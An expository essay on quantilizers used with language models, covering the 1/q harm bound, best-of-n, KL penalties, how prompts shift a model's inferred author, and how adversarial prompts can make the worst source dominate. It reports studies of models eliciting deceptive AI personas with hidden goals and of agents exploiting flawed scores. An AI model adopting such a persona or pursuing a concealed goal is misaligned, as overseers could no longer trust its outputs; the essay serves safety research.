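# How self-generated context and adversarial prompts shift the base distribution of a quantilized language model

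## What a quantilizer guarantees, and relative to what

A quantilizer chooses a good option without seeking the most extreme one. It starts from a base distribution, a source of outputs that the designer has some reason to trust. It ranks those outputs by a score and returns a random draw from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it draws from the best-scoring tenth. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization*. The main attraction of a quantilizer is the theorem that its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of sampling directly from the base distribution, however badly the designer chose the score.

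A large language model looks like a natural base distribution. Developers train it to predict text, most of which people wrote, so a sample from it is roughly something a person might have written. But the model has a separate distribution over outputs for every context, meaning all the text it conditions on, including instructions, user messages, documents and its own earlier output. The theorem holds relative to the conditional distribution, which is the distribution over next outputs given one particular context. Whoever writes the context therefore influences how useful the guarantee is, and the model often writes part of the context itself.

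### The definition and a two-line proof

Taylor set out to address the problem of a score that leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a program that maximizes its stock market winnings under an objective that omits market crashes. An older remedy, satisficing, accepts any option that is good enough, but building a maximizer and handing it the job is also good enough. A quantilizer will almost never delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution, however well delegation would score.

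*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the full definition of a quantilizer's distribution Q in terms of the base distribution P. The quantilizer ranks outputs from best score to worst, breaking ties in any order, and sets a cutoff where their cumulative probability under P reaches q. Each output y above the cutoff gets probability P(y)/q, the output that straddles it gets whatever probability remains, and everything below it gets zero. For example, if the best output has base probability 5%, the next has 10%, and the rest share 85%, then with q = 0.1 the best output rises to 50% and the second gets the other 50%. At q = 1, Q is the same as P. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over the outputs to which P gives some probability.

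The proof takes two lines:

Q(y) ≤ P(y) / q, for every output y

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(y) c(y), for every cost c ≥ 0

The top line is a density-ratio bound, which limits how many times likelier the procedure makes any output than the base distribution does. Outputs above the cutoff meet the bound because they receive exactly P(y)/q, and outputs below it do because they receive zero. The output that straddles the cutoff also meets it. That output and those above it have total base probability of at least q, so the remainder it receives cannot exceed P(y)/q. Multiplying the top line by c(y) and summing over all outputs gives the bottom line.

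Here c is the cost, a measure of harm that the score does not capture. The proof requires only that c is never negative, so the bound holds for every such cost, including those that the designer cannot write down or that nobody has thought of. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

The factor 1/q is exact when all the harm is in the top fraction q of the ranking, which is roughly where we should expect it to be if harmful shortcuts raise the score. Suppose one in 1,000 of the trading plans in the base distribution would crash the market, and these plans are also the most profitable. A 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them once in 100 tries on average, whereas a maximizer picks one every time.

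The theorem requires the cost to be non-negative. Suppose the score omits hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, and half the base's outputs carry an unscored benefit of 10 while the other half carry an unscored harm of 10. The base's average cost is zero, so ten times that average is also zero, yet a 0.1-quantilizer loses 10 every time if the harmful half ranks on top. Carey shows that a weaker bound holds when hidden benefits have a ceiling, and that this bound loosens as the ceiling rises. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base keeps any guarantee. One can avoid the issue by counting only harms, for instance by measuring how much worse an output is than doing nothing and setting the cost to zero when it is better. The theorem then holds, but it no longer covers benefits that selection throws away.

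Taylor's optimality theorem shows that if the designer knows only that the cost is non-negative and low on average under the base, no other procedure gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer for the same worst-case limit on expected cost. If a procedure makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, a cost that falls entirely on that output can break the limit.

The same argument settles some questions that readers raised under *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong. One asked why the procedure randomizes when it could always take the output at the 95th percentile. A fixed choice has probability 1, so if its base probability was one in a million, the procedure has made it a million times likelier, and the bound no longer holds. Another suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles to avoid the strange outputs at the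 very top. That band also has width 0.1, so its worst-case factor is also 10, and its outputs score worse. It would help only if the designer knew that the harm concentrates in the last few percent, which the theorem does not assume. A third worried that a clever system could flood the list with thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action. The fraction q measures base probability, so the number of variants makes no difference unless the base itself gives them more weight, which is the main concern when the base is a language model.

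Evidence on how quantilizers perform in practice is thin and somewhat mixed. Carey built three simulated control tasks, Mountain Car, Hopper and the Atari game Video Pinball, in which the score given to the agent differs from the real objective. The base was human play, ranging from 380 recorded games of Video Pinball to 3,835 attempts at Hopper. The quantilizers were neural networks that Carey trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction of that play. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning agents that maximized the given score exploited it and did badly on the real objective, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly improved on plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions.

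That result doesn't contradict the theorem, which bounds the damage from selection but doesn't guarantee an improvement over the base. Carey also points to two sources of error outside the proof: the experiment had only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximated the quantilizer. A language model that stands in for human behaviour has the same weakness, because the guarantee is relative to what the model would do and extends to the people it imitates only as far as the imitation is accurate.

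### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Few people run an exact quantilizer on a language model. A simpler method is best-of-n: draw n outputs, score them all, and return the highest-scoring one. It obeys the same kind of bound. Best-of-n can return y only if y turns up somewhere among the n draws. Each draw is y with probability P(y), and the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). So, writing B for the distribution of what best-of-n returns,

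B(y) ≤ n · P(y), for every output y

and the expected cost is at most n times the base's, by the same summation as before. The number of draws n plays the part of 1/q.

A commenter under *explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n almost as good as a quantilizer. Suppose n = 10 and q = 0.1, which give both methods the same worst-case factor of 10, and no single output has much probability. The 0.1-quantilizer always returns an output from the top tenth. Best-of-10 does so only when at least one of its ten draws lands there, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst case but a lower score on average.

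A closer approximation is to draw N outputs and return one at random from the best m. The expected number of copies of y among the draws is N · P(y), and each copy has at most a 1/m chance of being returned, so the probability of returning y is at most N/m times P(y). Drawing 1,000 outputs and choosing at random from the best 100 gives a factor of 10. Sampling error may shift the cut-off and slightly affect the score, but the cost bound still holds in full.

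Work on language models more often measures distance from the base by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio between two distributions:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) · log( Q(y) / P(y) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q moves away from P. The density-ratio bound limits it immediately. If no ratio Q(y)/P(y) exceeds 1/q, then no logarithm in the sum exceeds log(1/q), and neither does their average:

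KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ log(1/q)

For q = 0.1 the limit is log 10, about 2.3 in natural units, and the same argument gives log n for best-of-n.

A small KL divergence from the base does not, in turn, limit how much more likely a single output can become. Suppose a procedure samples from the base 99 times in 100, and otherwise returns one particular output whose base probability is one in a billion. Its KL divergence from the base is about 0.15, far below 2.3, but it makes that output ten million times more likely. If the output is catastrophic, the small KL divergence gives no protection. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for tuning a model towards outputs that people rate highly, usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the tuned model close to the starting model on average, but it does not provide a quantilizer's guarantee,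 because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for making a few outputs much more likely.

### One guarantee per context

Now put a language model in the base's place. Let x be the context, y the output, and P(y | x) the model's conditional distribution. Every formula so far acquires an x:

Q(y | x) ≤ P(y | x) / q

Σ Q(y | x) c(x, y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(y | x) c(x, y)

B(y | x) ≤ n · P(y | x)

KL( Q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x) ) ≤ log(1/q)

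The same proofs hold because x is fixed throughout. The cost now also depends on x, because a command that deletes a folder can be routine cleanup in one context and sabotage in another.

For a language model, the theorem becomes a separate bound for each context, with nothing connecting one bound to another. The bound for a context x compares the quantilizer with the model in that same x and contains no term for how x arose. It therefore treats a customer's routine question, a page of text that an attacker polished for a week, and a long transcript of the model's own earlier answers in the same way. This is easy to miss in the original setting, where the theorem concerns a single decision and leaves the situation implicit. Whoever writes a language model's context partly specifies the base distribution, and MIRI warned that quantilization depends heavily on that specification.

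The simplest cost is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not, so expected cost is the probability of harm. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the model alone to produce a harmful output. In a context where the model would do so once in 100,000 samples, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. In a context where the model would do so 20% of the time, the bound is 2, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The model, q and the score are the same in both contexts. The change of context alone raises the base rate by a factor of 20,000, while selection raises the probability of harm by at most a factor of 10.

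| Base's harm rate in the context | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 | 2 (vacuous) |
| 1 in 5 | 2 (vacuous) | 20 (vacuous) |

The bound is informative only when the base's harm rate is below q. Above that, harmful outputs can fill the entire top fraction, depending on how they score. In the 20% context, a 0.1-quantilizer might return harmful outputs every time or never. Raising q can't lower the limit below 20%, which is the limit with no selection at all (q = 1). These limits apply to a single choice, and the factor of 1/q can compound over a long series of choices.

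A developer could sample contexts from ordinary use, measure the base's average harm rate across them, and multiply by 1/q to get a bound that is valid for the same mix of contexts. Suppose the base's harm rate is one in 100,000 in 99 out of 100 contexts and 20% in the other. Its average harm rate is then about 0.2%, and the 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 2%, with nearly all of that coming from the one bad context. If attackers find the product and write half of the contexts, all of the bad kind, the base's average rises to about 10% and the bound to 100%. The developer's original measurement no longer applies, even though the quantilizer hasn't changed.

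### Human-like and low-harm

The theorem requires only that the base's expected cost be low in the context at hand, not that the base resemble a human. The formal condition in Carey is that the demonstrations have an expected hidden loss of at most some number k, which a random number generator could satisfy as well as a person could. The usual argument for using a language model as the base is that it writes like a person, so its outputs are mostly harmless. This argument conflates being humanlike with having a low expected cost.

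Similarity to human behavior is often a decent reason to expect little harm from a base distribution. People trade stocks every day without crashing the market, and a careful imitation of them would cause disasters at roughly the same rate. MIRI's example of a base distribution weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. The inference is strongest when the humans are competent, well-meaning and know the task.

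Output can have either of the two properties without the other. A model that falls into a loop and repeats the same sentence until it runs out of room produces text that no person would write, but it harms nobody. If a model is instead given the first six messages of a fraudster's correspondence with a victim and asked for the seventh, the most human-like continuation is the next step of the fraud. A better predictor does more damage in this context because it writes a more convincing message, so evidence that the model imitates people accurately is evidence against a low expected cost.

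The training text also contains a great deal of fiction, which, as one commenter under *explained simply quantilizers* observed, can skew a model's picture of what humans would do on some topics. Humans write thrillers, but the characters in them poison rivals and seize power stations far more often than real people do. This does no harm while the outputs are only read. But if software carries them out as actions, the rate at which people write about an act has replaced the rate at which they commit it, and the second rate was the reason for trusting a human base.

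Another commenter there says the model to trust as an imitator is the one that exists before any reinforcement learning. (Engineers call this the "base model", which is different from the base distribution. A quantilizer can use any model as its base.) Companies train their models further before deploying them, so deployed models are no longer pure predictors of human text. That training may well make them less harmful in ordinary contexts, and a lower expected cost is all the theorem requires. But the training also weakens the argument from resemblance, because a developer who quantilizes a deployed model can no longer cite human behaviour as the reason to expect a low base rate of harm. The developer has to measure that rate, and the measurement is reliable only for the contexts in which it was made.

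## How a prompt chooses the base distribution

A language model will continue a hospital leaflet as a cautious clinician would and a ransom note as a kidnapper would. Its parameters are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the context. Developers train the model on text by many writers, and to predict the next word well, it has to narrow down which sort of writer produced the words so far. The latent author is the kind of writer or source that the model implicitly infers from the context and continues. A prompt is evidence about the latent author, and different evidence gives a different base distribution.

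*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as back-inference, in which the model infers the hidden facts that most likely led to the text in its context. The result depends on what information the model already has. In one example, a prompt says that Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he wants to be near his family, while a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake. A designer can't easily tell from the prompt which inference a given model will make. The paper also argues that a capable model has to infer an author's circumstances as well as their personality, because what people write depends on their surroundings. "Author" here therefore includes the author's circumstances.

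### The mixture and its posterior

Suppose the model's distribution over whole texts is a weighted average of many sources. Source a has weight w(a) before any context arrives, and it writes a text t with probability P_a(t):

P(t) = Σ w(a) · P_a(t)

To find the distribution over outputs y after a context x, divide the probability of x followed by y by the probability of x alone:

P(y | x) = Σ w(a) · P_a(x) · P_a(y | x) / Σ w(b) · P_b(x)

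Collecting the factors that don't involve y gives another weighted average, with new weights:

P(y | x) = Σ w(a | x) · P_a(y | x)

w(a | x) = w(a) · P_a(x) / Σ w(b) · P_b(x)

The last line is Bayes' rule, and w(a | x) is the posterior weight of source a. For two sources the denominators cancel, leaving a rule that is easy to apply by hand:

w(a | x) / w(b | x) = [ w(a) / w(b) ] · [ P_a(x) / P_b(x) ]

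The odds between two authors after the context equal the odds before it, times the ratio of how likely each was to write it.

Expected cost averages in the same way. If C_a(x) is the expected cost when source a writes the continuation, the base's expected cost is Σ w(a | x) · C_a(x). *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent identity for expected utility. It holds exactly for an idealized model that has learned perfectly from data drawn from such a mixture, and only approximately for a trained one. A context can therefore raise the base's expected cost by moving weight towards worse sources, or by putting the same sources in a situation where they do more harm.

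For example, a base distribution might mix two sources, careful writers and reckless ones. Reckless writers have a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and produce a harmful output 20% of the time, while careful writers do so once in 100,000. Sentences are then added to the context, and a reckless writer is ten times as likely as a careful one to write each of them.

| Sentences in the context | Weight on reckless writers | Base's harm rate | Limit at q = 0.1 |
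|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% | 100% (vacuous) |
| 4 | 91% | 18% | 182% (vacuous) |

In the example, three sentences in the prompt are enough to make the quantilizer's bound useless. They don't have to be harmful or even rude. Each could contain slang or show a habit of skipping safety checks, as long as reckless writers produce such sentences ten times as often as careful writers do. A sentence that both groups write equally often doesn't change the odds that the writer is reckless, however alarming it sounds. The example probably overstates how quickly the odds shift, because it treats sentences as independent evidence once the author is fixed, and real sentences rarely are.

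One could try to avoid the question of authors by bounding the prompted model relative to human text in general. Given a prompt x, every text that begins with x has its probability divided by P(x), and every other text drops to zero. Carey pointed out on the Alignment Forum that this has the same form as a quantilizer with q = P(x), and concluded that the guarantees are very weak because q is so low. If a prompt has 20 words and each has, on average, a one in ten chance of following the last, P(x) is 10^-20 and the worst-case factor is 10^20. Most prompts fall far below this ceiling. The exact wording of a long, routine question is just as improbable, but careful and reckless people are about equally likely to ask it, so the prompt hardly changes the weight on each kind of author.

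### Evidence that models infer an author

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether real models follow the odds rule. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which a user asks whether the model would say some statement and the model answers yes or no in keeping with one persona, such as a psychopathic or a narcissistic one. They then measured how probable it was that the next answer would fit the persona too. With N exchanges in the context, their formula for the log odds of the persona is

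log odds = b + γ · N^(1 − α)

where b is the log odds before any examples, γ sets the strength of each example and α discounts later ones. With α = 0 each example would multiply the odds by the same amount, as in the table above. The measured discount was positive, so evidence built up more slowly than that. The formula still predicted the model's behaviour closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on data left out of the fit.

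The persona's probability barely moves at first, climbs steeply around the point where the log odds reach zero, and then levels off. A developer who measures a base's harm rate in contexts with ten examples may therefore see almost no change and have no warning of what happens at a hundred. Bigelow and colleagues used the formula to predict the crossover point, and their predictions correlated with the observed points at 0.97. But they worked with small models (the main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), considered only a persona and its opposite, and fitted the formula to averages over many contexts. They also measured yes or no answers about the persona's opinions, which are quite different from harmful actions.

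Two studies from 2026 examine the same inference in other ways. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reads the weight on each persona from the model's internal state as a list of first-person statements grows. By the end of the list, the weight on the correct persona averaged 0.96 across three personas. The study could not compare these weights with an exact posterior because a pretrained model's prior over personas is unknown. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarized news articles under 22 personas and was then asked, under each persona, whether it had written a given summary. In a panel of ten personas, it claimed a summary less often when the text had higher entropy (roughly, was harder to predict) under the default assistant than under the persona that wrote it, with a correlation of −0.88. The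 study suggests implicit Bayesian inference as an explanation, but its evidence is only correlational.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the mixture still largely describes deployed assistants, even though they have been through further training. On their account, pretraining teaches a distribution over characters, and later training shifts weight towards the ones that would behave as a good assistant should. The result is still a distribution, and their formal statement allows the conversation so far to condition it further. Part of their evidence is work by Chen and colleagues, who found directions inside models that correspond to traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and found that system prompts, examples in the context and training data all move a model along the same directions.

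The mixture may not fully describe how context moves the base. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that researchers often treat learning from context as approximate Bayesian inference, but that some dispute this. It also notes that models can deviate from correct probabilistic reasoning even when a task states the probabilities. Marks and colleagues describe strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. It is hard to see such a string as evidence of a compliant author, and they think it exploits something closer to a bug. The mixture therefore explains one way in which context moves the base, probably the main one in ordinary text, but a harm rate computed from plausible authors could be too low.

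### Asking for a good and capable author

Adam Jermyn's forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies this reasoning to quantilizers. No one knows how to write down a trustworthy base distribution, so Jermyn suggests training a model on human text and then prompting it to continue as a good person who wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. The continuation is roughly a sample of what good people would do, and the quantilizer can select among such continuations.

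The prompt doesn't guarantee a good author. As Jermyn points out, someone who isn't so good but believes they are fits it just as well. In the mixture, the prompt raises the weight of everyone likely to write such a sentence, and only some of them are good.

A single sample from this base is about as useful as a random good person. It is very unlikely to contain a plan for taking over the world or a solution to an open problem in quantum chemistry, because good people rarely write either. To get more useful output, Jermyn changes the prompt to ask for a good and "extremely capable" person. The output may then match that of the most capable humans, but the risk also rises. The model might continue as a brilliant biologist whose invention does a great deal of good but also makes pandemics easier to engineer. Jermyn considers this the ordinary danger of giving people more ability, which AI did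 not create.

The other way to get better output is to draw many samples and keep the best. The top sample might come from a biologist more capable than any alive today, or from the same biologist on the best day of their career. It might also come from a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and good biologist. Such an author can be so rare that a single sample almost never comes from it, but write so well that strong selection finds it, because selecting on score also shifts the weights among authors.

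Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little safety at a given level of power, because any gain in power over the model it samples from brings more danger, and any gain in safety comes with a loss of power. He also objects to the expense. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples takes 1,000 times as much computation but supplies only about 10 bits of selection, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000, and he suspects the money would be better spent on a larger model. He says he couldn't follow Taylor's argument for a variant with "targeted impact" and might be missing something there.

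An example in one of the replies shows how closely prompting and selection are related. If the training data carried scores, a designer could prompt for an output with a score in the top 5%, and the result would be a quantilizer with q = 0.05. Internet text has no such labels, but a phrase like "Nobel Prize-winning research" can have some of the same effect. Prompting for ability is then a kind of quantilizing in which the designer knows neither the score nor q. I think selection therefore has an easily overlooked advantage, which is that the designer can bound the added risk. Selecting the top thousandth multiplies the chance of reaching a deceptive author by at most 1,000, while writing "extremely capable" in a prompt gives the designer no comparable limit.

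Another commenter objected to the comparison, arguing that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter said nobody had proposed them as a way to make generative models safer. The results from Carey's control tasks partly support both sides, because quantilizers reliably beat the maximizers but not plain imitation.

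The same commenter expected the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to matter little, and thought the greater danger was that the training distribution is unsafe to begin with. The two-author table supports this, since three unremarkable sentences do more harm there than choosing q = 0.01 over q = 0.1. The commenter was more concerned about the computation required, but thought it might be avoided by filtering once and training a second model on the outputs that pass.

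Another reply was that the guarantee holds only if the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that useful limits exist. The theorem itself requires only a low average cost, but that average is hard to estimate without an upper limit. An outcome with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of 10 billion adds 10 to the average, and a developer who draws a million samples will almost certainly not see it.

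### When the likeliest author is an AI

Strong selection might reach Jermyn's deceptive AI by bad luck, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that a prompt can make such an AI the most probable author. They compare asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990 the players would have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a machine. As AI systems improve, the same becomes true of more kinds of output, and AI-written text also makes up a growing share of the training data.

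Under the odds rule, asking for better work can sharply raise the odds that the author is an AI rather than a human. Suppose an AI author has a prior weight of one in a million and would produce work of the requested quality half the time. If one human in 100 could produce it, the odds that the author is an AI are 1 to 20,000. If only one human in 10 million could, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the AI.

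Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a misaligned AI that writes to manipulate its readers. They ask what a model should predict when the prompt presents a full solution to AI alignment, dated a year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to finish in a year, so the model might assign more probability to a deceptive AI having written a false solution. The training data needn't contain text from such an AI, because a model trained on discussions of the possibility can still give it some probability. The model doesn't have to be superhuman either, since even a person trying to write what a malign superintelligence would write is a bad source of advice.

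The direct evidence for this is slight. In 2023 the group reported that a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an essay on the future of AI and, at the end, named the author as "an AI writer". When the question of who wrote the essay was placed at the top instead, the model answered "Sophia". The essay may have raised the probability of an AI author, or a byline at the end may be more typical of machine-written articles. The group acknowledges that fine-tuning could also have biased the result.

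In a newer example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock example of a rogue AI's goal. The researchers find it very implausible that anything in the model's later training rewarded that goal. More likely, the model represented its character as an AI and gave it a goal from the AIs described in its training text. So a context can elicit a dangerous AI character learned from that text. It is still a conjecture that a request for very good work would do so without such a hint.

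### What careful conditioning can do

As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues propose careful conditioning, which means choosing contexts that keep the probability on human authors while still asking for something useful. One difficulty is that a prompt can supply only text, and text can be false. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The added words shifted the distribution toward documents that claim to solve the problem, not all of which actually solve it.

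Much of Hubinger and colleagues' advice is about describing a situation in which powerful AI is less likely. The context could include reports of a long slump in AI research, or of a disaster that destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. Developers could also train only on text from before AI writing became common, or label training documents with their true dates and web addresses so that a prompt can specify a source more exactly. Or they could try to remove AI-written text from the training data so that the model might never learn to predict it. The researchers doubt that removal would be enough, because the model might still learn from a few missed documents, and because a superintelligence could achieve its goals by influencing what humans write.

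Adding reassuring details can also backfire. Suppose a malign AI that already exists has a prior weight of one in a million, and could fake any evidence the prompt mentions. The requested research result has a one in 100,000 chance of coming from humans, so the odds that the AI produced it are 1 to 10. Now suppose the prompt also mentions a slump in AI research that had a one in 50 chance of happening. The human explanation becomes 50 times less likely and the AI explanation does not change, so the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of the AI. The detail does help against AIs that someone would have to build later, because a slump makes those less likely. But Hubinger and colleagues conclude that once the whole context is less probable than a malign AI that may already exist, the AI is the better explanation for it.

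That floor is a reason to avoid long chains of work in which each output becomes part of the next prompt. A year of research that appears overnight is less likely than one that takes a year, and each output added to the prompt makes the context even less likely. Many separate runs with modest requests stay above the floor, but if each has an independent probability p of producing a deceptive author, it will take about 1/p runs on average to produce one.

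Their simplest recommendation is to ask for less. A designer can prepare a series of prompts that request increasingly impressive work, measure the results, and stop when they no longer improve. Past that point, a more ambitious prompt makes an AI author more likely without improving the results. Even careful conditioning can only produce work that some conceivable group of humans could have done, since anything beyond that practically requires an AI author.

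### Choosing a safer base on purpose

Designers can use the same mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues present conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from a language model, and developers have relied on it from early on. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 project in which Askell and colleagues got a model with no further training to behave as a basic assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. For a quantilizer, the same step would lower the base distribution's expected cost, which the factor 1/q multiplies, and this can help far more than a cautious choice of q.

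Developers can also change the weights during training, before there is any context. Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, since much existing fiction portrays AIs like HAL 9000 and the Terminator. They report that in a similar experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), the assistant behaved better when the pretraining data had more descriptions of well-behaved AI and worse when it had more descriptions of malign AI.

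How long such a head start lasts depends on how evidence accumulates. In the two-author example, cutting the prior weight of reckless writers from one in 1,000 to one in a million raises the number of sentences needed to reach even odds from three to six. The head start lasts longer under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, because later examples count for less. If α were 0.5, doubling the initial log odds against a persona would quadruple the number of examples needed to overcome it. The context can still overcome the head start eventually, even when no one intends it to. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found that emotional conversations alone could move models away from their usual assistant character.

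## Prompts written by an adversary

A developer who measures the base's average harm rate over ordinary prompts gets a bound for more prompts of the same kind, but an adversary doesn't draw from that mix. An adversarial prompt is text that someone chose to make the conditional distribution as harmful as possible, so the average over contexts has to give way to a maximum:

max over x of Σ Q(y | x) c(x, y) ≤ (1/q) · max over x of Σ P(y | x) c(x, y)

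A model's average harm rate across contexts can be far below its maximum. Suppose a model does harm every time in one context out of ten million and never in the others. In ordinary use its harm rate is one in ten million, and the harm rate of a 0.1-quantilizer built on it is at most one in a million. An adversary who knows the bad context can use it as the prompt and get harm every time, whatever the value of q.

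The guarantee's value against an adversary depends on how bad the worst context is for a real language model. The guarantee would still be worth having if that context were only mildly bad.

### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that the worst context is about as bad as the worst source in the mixture. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score B between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness or honesty. They measure a model's behaviour after a prompt by the average score of the next sentence it writes. They then split the model's distribution over texts into an ill-behaved source P₋ and a well-behaved source P₊:

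P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

This is the mixture of latent authors from the previous section, with the authors gathered into two groups. Three numbers describe it:

- α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. (Bigelow and colleagues used the same letter for the discount on later examples.)
- β is the distinguishability of the two sources. Take any number of sentences from P₋ and compare how each source would continue them. The KL divergence of P₋ from P₊ over the next sentence must exceed β on average.
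- γ is a ceiling on how well the ill-behaved source behaves. Its average score must be no higher than γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.

Theorem 1 then guarantees that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

(1/β) · ( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 )

To prove it, Wolf and colleagues take the prompt from P₋ itself. Each sentence from that source raises log( P₋(s) / P₊(s) ) by more than β on average, so k sentences raise it by more than kβ on average, and at least one text of that length must do as well as the average. That text, used as a prompt, multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved source by more than e^(kβ). The model's average score then differs from the ill-behaved source's by at most

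2 · [ (1 − α) / α ] · [ P₊(s) / P₋(s) ]

which is below ε at the stated length.

The prompt can be very short. If log 1/α = 20, which gives the ill-behaved source a weight of about one in 500 million, and β = 10 and ε = 0.1, then the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4 sentences. So few are needed because each sentence multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If developers cut α by another factor of 1,000, the adversary needs only about 0.7 more sentences. In the previous section's two-author example, each sentence multiplied the odds by only 10, which corresponds to β = 2.3.

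For a quantilizer, the score can be converted into a cost, c = (1 − B)/2, which is 1 for the worst sentences and 0 for the best. If γ = −1 and ε = 0.1, the prompt pushes the base's expected cost above 0.95, so the quantilizer's limit on expected cost at q = 0.1 is at least 9.5. Theorem 1 therefore gives a lower bound on the base's expected cost, which must be small for the quantilizer's limit to be useful.

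### Defences that make the prompt longer

Developers usually put instructions of their own in front of the user's text. Theorem 2 covers a protective prefix s₀ that comes from the well-behaved source. The prefix is evidence for P₊, and the adversary has to outweigh it. The extra length is at most

(β′/β) · |s₀| + (σ/β) · √( |s₀| / δ ) + 1

where |s₀| is the number of sentences in the prefix, β′ is a ceiling on how much a well-behaved sentence favours P₊ on average, σ measures how much the evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the result fails for a given prefix. With the values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one behaviour (β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50) and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence prefix adds up to about 20 sentences. The cost to the adversary grows in proportion to the prefix, but current models accept contexts of many thousands of sentences, so there is plenty of room.

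Theorem 3 covers conversations. If the user's opening message is too short to shift the odds far enough, the model will probably refuse, and the refusal becomes part of the context. The model's replies then count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so self-generated context helps the developer here. The user's text has to outweigh every reply as well as the original odds. With β′/β = 1.5, four replies of five sentences each would require up to 30 more sentences from the user, before allowances for chance. Limiting the length of each message doesn't prevent the user from supplying them, because the text can be spread over several turns.

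Theorem 4 concerns best-of-n in the case most favourable to selection, where the score measures exactly what the designer cares about, good behaviour. Let w be the weight of the ill-behaved source after the prompt. Best-of-n returns a well-behaved sentence if any of the n draws comes from the well-behaved source, so it fails only when all n come from the ill-behaved one, with probability w^n. To make that probability close to 1, the adversary needs odds about n times higher, which adds only log n / β sentences to the prompt. In the example above, best-of-16 raises the required length from about 2.4 sentences to about 2.65, so the adversary needs three whole sentences either way.

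The proof of Theorem 4 has a gap. It treats the best of n draws from the ill-behaved source P₋ as a single ordinary draw, which is correct only if all of that source's outputs are equally bad. Suppose the source produces a good sentence a quarter of the time and a terrible one otherwise, for an average score of −0.5. Even if the prompt has moved all the weight to this source, the best of 16 draws is a good sentence about 99% of the time. Selecting for good behaviour can therefore improve the output far more than the theorem allows, provided some good outputs remain possible in the harmful context.

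If the context leaves very few good outputs, selection can fail however accurate the score is. When 95% of the base model's outputs are harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks every harmless output above every harmful one still returns a harmful output half the time, because harmless outputs fill only half of the top tenth. Best-of-16 returns a harmful output 44% of the time in the same context.

A quantilizer's score usually measures something other than harmlessness, and harmful outputs may rank highest. Selection then helps the adversary. With β = 10, the adversary needs only about 0.3 of a sentence less text to reach an even chance of harm under best-of-16 than under plain sampling. When the score perfectly rewards good behaviour and only the ill-behaved source does harm, the adversary needs only about 0.3 of a sentence more.

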